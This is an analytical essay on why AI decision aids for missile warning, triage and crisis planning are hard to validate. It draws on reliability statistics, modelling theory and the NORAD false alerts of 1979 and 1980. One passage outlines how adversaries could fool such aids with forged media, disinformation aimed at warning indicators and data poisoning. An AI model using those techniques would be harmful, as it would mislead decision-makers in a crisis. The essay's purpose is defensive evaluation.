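# Validating AI decision aids for emergencies that cannot be rehearsed

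## What these decision aids do and why they are hard to validate

A decision aid is a system that gives a person warnings, assessments, rankings or recommended actions but leaves the decision to that person. A navigation app, for example, proposes a route that the driver is free to ignore. Ordinary use shows whether most decision aids work, since a driver finds out within the hour that a route was bad. But nobody can realistically stage a nuclear alert, a disaster with hundreds of casualties or a military crisis between states, so the first true test of an aid built for one may be the emergency itself. Whoever buys or uses such an aid has to decide beforehand what evidence would justify relying on it, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made that more urgent.

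### Three situations

When satellites pick up heat resembling missile engines, an officer in a warning centre has minutes to tell superiors whether an attack is under way. A decision aid here detects an object, classifies it as a missile or something harmless, and predicts where it will land. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that existing US systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to operators. AI is beginning to play a limited role. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, issued a call for bids titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The unit wants software that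 fuses radar, satellite imagery, video and classified reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. The call covers space and missile threats in general and does not single out nuclear ones.

A medic and two colleagues find forty casualties at a bombed station. They have to sort the injured by urgency, which is called triage. A triage aid classifies each casualty, predicts who will get worse and ranks them for treatment. The traditional aid is a rule short enough to print on a card, based on whether the person can walk, is breathing, has a pulse and follows simple commands. An AI version would use vital signs or camera images to estimate the chance that someone needs a lifesaving procedure soon. Much of that work is still research.

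A commander in a crisis receives a list of options from the staff, with a recommendation at the top. AI has gone further here than in the other two situations. Palantir's Maven Smart System gathers data from many sources onto one digital map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that its image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and the user can then compare ways of striking them by constraints such as time to strike. Every US combatant command was using Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and US forces used AI for analysis and planning in that year's war with Iran. On June 25, MeriTalk reported, the Pentagon announced the Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own).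 The agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War, the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, says the network does not autonomously select or strike targets.

It is harder to establish how close any of this comes to nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military AI to make better and faster decisions. But official statements provide little information, so SIPRI (2026) had to rely on technical journals, press coverage and industry reports for a survey of China, India and the United States. The News (2026), covering the institute's latest yearbook, reported that AI's nuclear role is currently believed to be limited to support functions, such as maintenance and monitoring. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear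 Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continues on, for instance, the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. However, the head of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of the country's nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission of making sense of vast data streams, as quoted by Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

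The accounts are compatible if AI is used on the information around a nuclear decision but not on the decision itself. This indirect influence is a central worry in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), written by a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre. An image-recognition tool in a conventional targeting system, or a language model (a text-trained AI system that answers questions in words) on an analyst's desk, can shape an assessment that reaches a president, and the most senior decision-makers may not know that it did.

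### The vocabulary of testing

*Verification* means checking that a system matches its designers' specification. DIU's call sets a five-second limit between the arrival of data and its display, which an engineer can verify with a clock. *Validation* means checking that a system is good enough for a stated use in the real world, for example that its alerts are accurate enough on patchy data for an officer to act on them. A tool that meets the time limit can still give false alerts. The call makes the time limit a requirement, but lists a demonstrated ability to validate the software against representative operational cases as a "differentiator", an extra that strengthens a bid. However, bidders must provide documentation so that the government can run its own evaluation.

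*Ground truth* is an independently known right answer that testers can score an output against. When the crew at a test range fires a missile, they know what they fired and when, so testers can mark each track the software reports as right or wrong.

The *base rate* is how often the event of interest occurs among all the occasions when people use the aid. When it is very low, even a system with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in a million of the signals that a warning system examines is a real attack, and the system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless signals. Out of a billion signals, it would raise 990 true alarms and about a million false ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be genuine.

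*External validity* is the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. For example, a triage aid may do well on volunteers with painted wounds in a sunny car park, but its external validity depends on whether it does as well on real patients in smoke at night.

### Five obstacles

Little data from nuclear crises exists, as *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) points out, and data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis are a poor substitute. A model trained on them is more likely to miss or misread the signals. Engineers can study the false alarms that warning systems have produced, such as a Soviet one in September 1983 that reported five American missiles where there were none, but no warning system has ever faced a real nuclear attack. Engineers must therefore infer a system's detection rate for attacks from test launches and other missiles, however long it has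 been in service.

**Exercises cannot reproduce the stakes and stress of a real emergency.** Officers in an exercise know that no city will burn, and medics in a drill know that the casualties are not really hurt. This matters more because the aid leaves the decision to a person, so the person and the aid need to be validated together. Shanahan expects people to trust machines too readily when time is short and the situation is unclear. An exercise realistic enough to reproduce that state of mind would have to convince its participants that the attack was real, which in the nuclear case could start a war. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient", since no current simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis.

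A decision aid is hard to validate when experts don't agree on the right answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave language models 151 expert-written scenarios with no answer key, because even experts can disagree starkly about what a state should do. Serving officers reviewed a subset of the scenarios and judged all of those valid, so professionals can agree that a question is realistic without agreeing on the answer. The researchers could measure how much the models' choices varied, but not whether they were correct.

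How serious this problem is depends on the question the aid has to answer. Whether a missile left its silo is a matter of fact. Whether the launch is a genuine threat is harder to judge, because it depends on political and military context that, as Agahi notes, an AI system may lack. Experts may not agree on whether to respond with a threat of one's own. Triage involves both questions of fact and questions of judgment. Surgeons can find out afterwards who was bleeding internally, but whether to spend twenty minutes on one gravely hurt child or on three adults depends partly on values.

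Outcomes alone can't show whether a decision aid recommended the better option, because only the chosen option's outcome is observed. If a commander chooses a blockade over an air strike, nobody learns how the strike would have gone. Medical trials get round this problem by assigning treatments at random to many similar patients and comparing the averages. Crises don't come in large batches of similar cases, and no government would choose its response to one at random. In triage, the missing outcome can even make an aid look more accurate than it is. If the aid marks a casualty as beyond saving and the medic moves on, the casualty's death is recorded as a correct prediction, even if surgery would have worked.

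A test measures a decision aid's performance on the inputs used at the time, but an adversary who learns what the aid looks for can change those inputs. Shanahan's examples are forged audio or video of political leaders and machine-written disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning staff watch. Kimball adds data poisoning, the corruption of the material from which a model learns. Against an intelligent opponent, a good test score becomes less reliable over time, and publishing the details may speed this up.

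These obstacles do not weigh equally on the officer, the medic and the commander.

| Obstacle | Missile warning | Mass-casualty triage | Options in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few events | Severe: no real nuclear attack on any warning system | Partial: many single injuries on record, few comparable disasters | Severe: each crisis has its own states, weapons and history |
| Stakes and stress | Severe | Partial: medics meet real stress in daily work, seldom on this scale | Severe |
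| No agreed right answer | Slight for "is it a missile?", greater for intent | Partial: medical facts are checkable, priorities are not | Severe |
| Unseen outcomes | Slight for the warning, which time proves true or false; severe for the response | Severe for casualties left untreated | Severe |
| Adapting opponents | Severe | Slight: wounds do not adapt, though an attacker can choose an unfamiliar weapon | Severe |

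Triage aids are the easiest to validate, because everyday emergency medicine supplies plenty of partly relevant evidence. Aids that list options for a commander are the hardest to validate, and they are also where AI is spreading fastest. Missile warning is unusual because a right answer exists, but there is no real event to test the system on.

### What can be rehearsed

These aids can still be tested in several ways. Engineers can point sensors at test launches. Agahi describes using AI to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, and to find odd patterns in sensor readings that indicate faulty equipment. Both uses can be scored against ground truth. Testers can feed the software data at DIU's specified peak of about five gigabytes a minute to see whether it keeps up. Commands can drill their crews and cut the main communication line to see whether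 the backup works. People can also practise with the aid itself. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes regular experiments in which soldiers try out COA-GPT, an experimental AI planning tool, and show the researchers what goes wrong when they work with it.

These tests don't show how the parts behave together. If detection, classification, communication and the operator's reading of the screen each work 99 times in 100, and their failures are independent, the whole chain works about 96 times in 100 (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961). Testing the parts separately can support each of the four figures but not the assumption of independence. A crisis can easily break that assumption, since one jamming campaign or one forged message can degrade several parts at once. Shanahan warns of this kind of cascade, in which a small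 error in one model grows as it passes through others.

Component tests can show that an aid recognises a missile, but they give no evidence on whether it would be right to conclude that a war has begun or to recommend a particular reply. What cannot be tested is therefore limited to how the full chain of people and machines would behave in a real crisis, and to judgements that have no known correct answer.

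### Why human control does not settle the matter

Governments have responded to worries about AI and nuclear weapons mainly by promising that humans will make any decision on nuclear use. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made this promise, in differing words: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. North Korea and Israel have not.

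The nuclear powers word their commitments to human control quite differently, as the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for both "informing and executing" the president's decisions. India's statement of February 2026 covers only the decisions themselves. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role, yet in 2024 it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements on military AI, arguing that the law does not define it. As of July 2026 the nuclear powers had no agreed guidelines on how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations and were holding no talks on how to put human control into practice. The UN General Assembly had urged them in December 2025 to publish policies for doing so.

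Even a perfectly drafted pledge would not affect the quality of the advice. A president could receive a false warning with a high confidence score, think about it for four minutes and order retaliation. The government would still have kept its pledge, because a human made the decision. Kimball, who calls the principle necessary but clearly insufficient, describes a related case in which leaders with little time receive a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms. They have much less control over what is on the menu than over which option they choose.

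Defenders of the pledges can reply that a human check has worked before. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the alarm was probably false. According to Messmer, Petrov doubted it because an American attack with only five missiles seemed unlikely and because he knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. But a human check protects against bad advice when the human has time and a reason for doubt that does not come from the machine. Like Petrov, an officer working with an AI aid would need to know how well the system has been tested, including where it tends to fail.

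## What tests can prove about rare events

A tester can tell that officer how many times the aid has run without a mistake. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs and how closely they resembled the emergency.

### The rule of three

Suppose an aid fails on a fraction *p* of the occasions when people use it. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can ask how large *p* could be before such a run of luck became implausible. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, so the largest plausible *p* solves

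(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By this result, known as the rule of three, if *n* independent, representative trials show no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials, or 82 years at one a day.

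The bound means that an aid with a worse failure rate would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives about 4,600 clean trials for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/*n*. If engineers then repair the fault, the cautious course according to Littlewood is to treat the repaired program as new and count again from zero, because the repair may have introduced another fault. Developers who retrain an AI model every few months may never collect 30,000 trials on one version.

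Trials are *representative* when they contain the same situations as real use, in the same proportions. Tests of emergency aids fail this condition because nobody knows what the next nuclear alert or bombing will look like, and most of the data that testers can collect come from ordinary days. Suppose a warning aid handles 30,000 recorded inputs without a failure, but only 1 in 1,000 of them resembles what its sensors would pick up in a real crisis. With only 30 relevant trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on the failure rate in a crisis, a thousand times higher than the 1 in 10,000 bound calculated from all 30,000. If none of the inputs resembles a crisis, the test gives no bound for one.

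Some rare emergencies allow a representative test. A nuclear reactor seldom needs its emergency protection system, but engineers can simulate the demands on it accurately. Littlewood reports that the tests before licensing at the Sizewell B power station in England were intensive but did not reflect the real mix of demands, so assessors could not calculate a failure rate from them. Experts judged that the evidence as a whole supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 demands, but not the 1 in 10,000 originally required. A review of the wider plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough. Engineers later ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands. No comparable simulator exists for a nuclear crisis, where the demands on an aid depend on what frightened or deceptive people do.

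The trials must also be independent. A thousand slightly altered copies of one test launch are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Salako and Muhammad (2025) note in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that even small departures from independence can significantly affect the conclusions.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation is the extreme case. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, between failures. They calculated that testers would wait over a million years for the first failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000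 copies at once.

Engineers fix faults as they test, but frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take ever longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in a program from an earlier experiment, which had failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

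How much backup programs reduce the risk of failure depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the computer takes a majority vote, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, any given pair fails together once in a trillion runs. There are three pairs, so the vote goes wrong about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, this is roughly one chance in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the hourly chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

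Testing cannot settle which of these figures is right. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would then fail together about once in ten billion hours, but suppose the real versions fail together once in ten million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Experiments can refute independence in unreliable software, where joint failures are common enough to see. Knight and Leveson did this by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and finding far more joint failures than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli write that for very reliable software, "negative results are possible, but never positive results".

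Versions fail together partly because programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so if version A fails on an input, version B is more likely to fail on it too. The same applies to two AI models that both have to interpret a blurred image, even if different companies built them.

Littlewood describes a design that needs a weaker assumption, in which a complex main system has a backup simple enough that engineers might prove it free of faults. If the main system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, the pair fails on at most 1 in a million demands, provided that a fault in the backup is unrelated to the main system's failures. This could help with a simple safeguard, such as a rule that blocks an alert when a sensor reports its own malfunction, but not with deciding whether a launch is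 hostile, because no simple program can do that.

Butler and Finelli's target is far stricter than most decision aids would need, since a person decides whether to act on the advice. Their paper also describes an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but a system that received one a month could be shown to meet the same target after 16 days of testing at ten inputs a second. People consult some emergency aids even less often, so the number of trials may be manageable. However, testers must also decide whether each answer was correct, which Butler and Finelli warn can take much longer than producing it, and fast testing does not make the inputs representative.

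Littlewood and Strigini considered an assessor who initially treats every value of a system's failure rate as equally plausible. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the assessor's probability that the system survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure thus has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in 1,000 of surviving the next million.

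An assessor needs grounds other than the test to expect more than this. In one of their examples, an assessor who has seen 1,000 clean hours concludes that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor had to put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test added only four percentage points. A developer's good record provides some grounds, but they are limited. If all ten of a firm's previous systems met the standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one does is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%.

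Readers often took the 1993 paper to mean that nobody can ever support a claim of a failure rate below some fixed figure, such as 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote it, rejected this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They explain that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the source of ground truth, and an aid that ranks responses to a blockade has no such source.

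### Adding what assessors knew before the test

Assessors usually know something about how engineers built a system and how its parts have performed elsewhere. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to state only the parts they can defend, for example that they are 80% sure the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. It then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those parts and the test results.

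The cautious method can require far more testing. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many failure-free trials would justify 99% confidence that a system will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who treats every failure rate as equally plausible needs 4,602. If the assessor specifies only a few points of that prior distribution, the number rises to 46,861, so the seemingly neutral assumption had replaced about 42,000 trials. Under some partial priors, a single failure makes the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found a similar gap for self-driving cars. With 43 deaths assumed during test driving, the cautious method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

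Strong prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. If an assessor is 90% sure that a program contains no faults, the chance that it survives any number of uses is at least 90%. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this idea to explain how regulators can approve an airliner after perhaps 1,000 test flights when the type may eventually make hundreds of millions. At first, regulators need confidence only in a few aircraft for about six months. If those aircraft fly without failure, their record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on.

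This argument requires a real chance that the software is perfect and a period of service that tests it. An AI classifier working on noisy signals will make some errors, so it cannot be perfect. Six months without an attack do not test whether a warning system would miss one. A triage aid could be tested more in service, since ambulance crews could use it every day, though mostly on one or two patients at a time.

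*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a way to carry evidence from one setting to another, which might allow that everyday record to count towards a disaster. In its numerical example, a self-driving car has completed 1,000 winter driving scenarios without failure, and its owners want to make a claim about its safety in summer. Difficult conditions are rarer in summer (9% of scenarios against 14%), so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no less safe then. Under that assumption, the 1,000 winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving eventually stops helping, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the car is at least as safe in summer.

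Unlike the car, which moves from harder conditions to easier ones, an emergency aid moves from quiet days to a crisis. To use the same method, an assessor would have to argue that a nuclear alert is no harder for the aid than peacetime monitoring, or that a bombed station is no harder than a road accident. Jamming, missing data and unfamiliar injuries are all reasons to think the emergencies are harder.

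### What an alarm is worth

As in the earlier example of a billion signals, a low base rate can make most alarms false. Suppose that on any given day the probability of an attack is 1 in a million, that the system detects 99.9% of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on 1 peaceful day in 10,000. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true probability of a nuclear attack. Bayes' rule divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

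P(attack | alarm) = (0.000001 × 0.999) / (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099.

The system gives a false alarm only once in about 27 years, yet an alarm is real about 1% of the time.

Now suppose a second, independent sensor of the same quality raises the alarm on the same day. The chance that both sensors detect a real attack is 0.999², or about 99.8%. The chance that both raise a false alarm is 0.0001², or 1 in 100 million. With these values in the formula, the probability of an attack rises to about 99%.

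A fault that affects both sensors removes the gain. Both might react to the same reflection of sunlight, or their signals might pass through the same faulty software. An exercise scenario can also make separate sources seem to agree if it leaks into the live system, as happened in 1979 at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command. The table uses the same illustrative inputs but varies the share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a common cause and so trigger both sensors.

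| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance of a joint false alarm per day | Probability that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| 1% | About 1 in a million | 50% |
| 10% | About 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| All | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

If only one false alarm in a hundred has a common cause, the officer's near-certainty falls to about 50%. Testing could not rule this out. By the rule of three, showing that joint false alarms occur on fewer than 1 day in 100 million would take 300 million days, or about 820,000 years. The argument that the sensors fail independently therefore has to rest on their design. Butler and Finelli accept that hardware can fail independently when engineers house, power and shield the units separately. But if two such sensors feed a single AI model, any fault in the model affects both.

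The probability that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. If a crisis raises the daily probability of attack to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm from the same system has about a 91% chance of being real. A confidence score on an alert therefore includes an assumption about how likely war was beforehand, and the officer needs to know that assumption. The false-alarm rate may also change in a crisis, for instance if the other side starts moving missiles or jamming sensors.

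Bayes' rule needs separate rates for misses and false alarms, so testers have to record them separately. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that when the logs of a car's safety monitor show that an error occurred but not which kind, even assessors who try to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. They also point out that a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary, so the accuracy of the label "false alarm" depends on how well assessors reconstruct what would have happened without braking.

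### Using a model that nobody has validated

An aid that recommends options relies on a model, written by engineers or learned from data, of how events would unfold. If the aid is for war, usually nobody has validated its model. In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) found six legitimate uses for a bad model, each with its own standard of success. Hodges, who worked at the research organisation RAND, calls a model bad if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if there are no clear data for or against it. Most military combat models are bad in at least one of these senses.

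| Use | An example from Hodges | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Displays showing where the US Air Force's spare parts are | Check that it reads and summarises the data correctly |
| Driving an automatic system | A traffic model that controls entry to a motorway | Measure how well the whole system performs |
| Arguing from a limiting case | Rejecting a weapon that fails even in a simulator kinder than combat | Establish in which direction the model departs from reality |
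| Helping people think, including as a decision aid | A spreadsheet that suggests how to redistribute wartime supplies | Check its suggestions against outside evidence |
| Selling an idea | An architect's scale model | See whether it conveys the idea, and add suitable warnings |
| Training | A railway simulator with a deliberately unrealistic side view | Measure whether trainees learn the intended behaviour |

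A decision aid with an unvalidated model can suggest ideas but cannot show that they are correct. The developers of the supplies spreadsheet did not claim it was a good model. It worked quickly and thoroughly, so it could produce moves that a planner would never have considered, and the planner had knowledge that could not be built into it. But the reasons for accepting a move had to come from outside the model. As Hodges writes, "A bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth". He compares combat models to a cheaper source of ideas, his fifteen-year-old nephew, who could fill in the numbers on blank briefing charts. If researchers then found a plausible explanation for the nephew's numbers, they would be in the same logical position as if the numbers had come from a combat model.

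The comparison is deliberately unfair, since a model may contain real knowledge about ranges or fuel. Still, it shows that an officer has to find independent reasons for a recommendation. A logistics planner may have all afternoon to do this, but an officer with four minutes may not have enough time, and the suggestion can then easily become the decision. Hodges also warns that the numbers from such models create an "unbearable temptation" to treat them as findings. A success probability printed beside each option would create the same temptation.

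His advice against testing an automatic system in a simulation that shares its assumptions also applies to decision aids. The Air Force's DRIVE program scheduled repairs using a model in which parts failed more predictably than they do in reality. If its developers had tested it in a simulation with equally predictable failures, it would have done well for the wrong reason. Such a simulation is the easiest possible test because it, "unlike the cruel world, satisfies the system's assumptions". The proper test was whether DRIVE improved actual repairs. An AI planner that learns tactics in a combat simulator and is then tested in the same simulator has the same problem. If the simulator's enemy never uses decoys, neither the training nor the test will reveal that the planner cannot recognise them.

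A test that is easier than real conditions can still be useful for ruling out a system. One of Hodges's colleagues defended the combat simulator JANUS on these grounds. In JANUS, a proposed weapon works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident, so a weapon that performs badly there should do worse in battle. But a weapon that performs well may still fail in battle, so the result cannot justify buying it. Similarly, a headquarters facing jamming should not rely on a planning aid that loses track of friendly units when communications are perfect, but passing that test is little evidence of how an aid would cope with jamming.

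Failing a test justifies rejecting an aid only if the test was easier than the real emergency in the respect that caused the failure. A camera-based triage aid, for example, might misread painted wounds in a test but recognise real ones. Hodges therefore requires analysts to show how the model differs from reality and which option the differences favour, and he notes that this becomes harder as models grow more complicated.

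Engineers can judge a bridge safe for its expected traffic by testing it with a heavier load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this method works poorly for software because software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, not when some measurable stress becomes too great. An aid might handle a thousand simultaneous missile tracks and then fail on three that cross in an unusual way.

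### How far a model can be confirmed

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue more generally, in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, that tests can only partly confirm a model of an open system, which is one whose behaviour depends on conditions that the model leaves out or that people know incompletely. Their main examples are groundwater models, some of which governments use to judge whether a nuclear waste site will be safe. They use "verification" to mean proof that a model is true, a much stronger standard than checking software against a specification.

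Oreskes and colleagues argue that any prediction rests on many background assumptions, such as how easily water moves through the rock between two boreholes. If the prediction fails, modellers may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong. If it succeeds, two errors may have cancelled out, or a different model might have predicted the same thing. Inferring from the success that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, if a writer promises to stay at home and work when it rains, a friend who finds the writer at home cannot conclude that it is raining. Passing more tests, and more varied ones, makes a model more probable but does not prove it. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five models that researchers checked against later events. None had predicted the future accurately, and modellers had fitted several of them to short records that missed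 much of the natural range of conditions.

This logical point applies to every claim about the physical world, including the claim that a particular aircraft is safe, so it is not a reason to reject decision aids in particular. A user needs an aid's advice to be good often enough, even if the model inside it isn't true. The rule of three can bound the failure rate without assumptions about how the software works.

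Oreskes and colleagues object to standards of the form "adequate for a given purpose" because they leave open whether the chosen standard is itself adequate. An army could declare a triage aid adequate because it agrees with the printed card, even if nobody had shown that the card sorts casualties well. The objection is fair and gives a reason to defend the standard openly, but it doesn't show that no standard could be good enough.

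The practical part of their argument is stronger, and it affects some aids much more than others. Hot exhaust gives off infrared radiation in the same way in a test as in a war, so varied test launches can provide strong evidence that a missile detector works, at least until an opponent introduces a new missile or decoy. A government's reaction to a blockade depends on leaders, alliances and domestic politics, all of which change between crises, so an aid's success in predicting past reactions would be much weaker evidence that it can predict the next one.

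Developers can also weaken their evidence that an aid works by using the test data to revise it. Oreskes and colleagues describe modellers who set aside part of their data for a final check, find a mismatch and adjust the model again. The model has then been fitted to those data too, so they no longer provide a separate test. The same happens when developers revise an aid after every poor score on a fixed set of crisis scenarios.

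Oreskes and colleagues think modellers should describe a model's performance in relative terms, for instance against another model of the same site. For a decision aid, the natural comparison is with the same officers working without it, or with a simple printed rule. This comparison doesn't require anyone to claim that the aid's model is true, and it addresses the choice a buyer faces. But an aid that beats unaided officers on recorded cases or in an exercise may still do worse than them in a real crisis, if the crisis differs from those tests in ways that people notice but the aid does not detect.

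## What service revealed about earlier systems

Governments have used decision aids in real alerts and wars for decades, and investigators have usually examined the serious failures. Their findings identify the fault behind a failure, which a count of successful runs cannot do. Testers can then ask whether anyone could have found that fault beforehand.

### NORAD's warning computers

In 1979 NORAD ran its missile warning on a system called 427M. Satellites and radars around the world sent readings to computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers turned the readings into displays of incoming missiles and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's main command centre, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions,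 according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors.

The Air Force had been warned that the system was weak. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had required NORAD to use a standard military computer that was not designed for continuous real-time work. In 1978 GAO found that NORAD had postponed 49 specific warning requirements because the computers lacked the capacity. GAO recommended a redesign and a better power supply, but nobody took effective action, and the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981).

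NORAD was also testing software on the live system. Its officials had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer but got no money for one, as the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) recounts from declassified messages.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack from a test appeared on the live warning displays. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and its officers could not tell at first that they were false. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, their officers had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected no missiles. Officers on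 an emergency conference call judged the attack false in under six minutes. Meanwhile, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war had taken off without the president aboard.

Testers could have exposed this fault by asking whether test data could reach the live displays at all. They would have had little chance of producing the exact failure, since even engineers who knew what had happened could not repeat it. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the failure, and that it might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD's request for a separate computer suggests that its staff had asked whether test data could reach the displays. NORAD later separated testing from the live displays by building an off-site test facility for $16 million.

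### A faulty chip

The alerts of June 1980 had a different cause, a failed chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. To check that its lines to the other command posts were open, NORAD constantly sent them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. When the chip failed, it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

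At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The Pentagon's screens then showed 200 missiles, and later 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

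Engineers installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. It recurred three days later, the program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, investigated both incidents for the Senate. Air Force officers told them that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false, for three reasons. The sensors had detected no missiles. The numbers did not follow any pattern a real attack would produce. And the command posts were seeing different information, although they were supposed to have the same.

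NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles. Staff there could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

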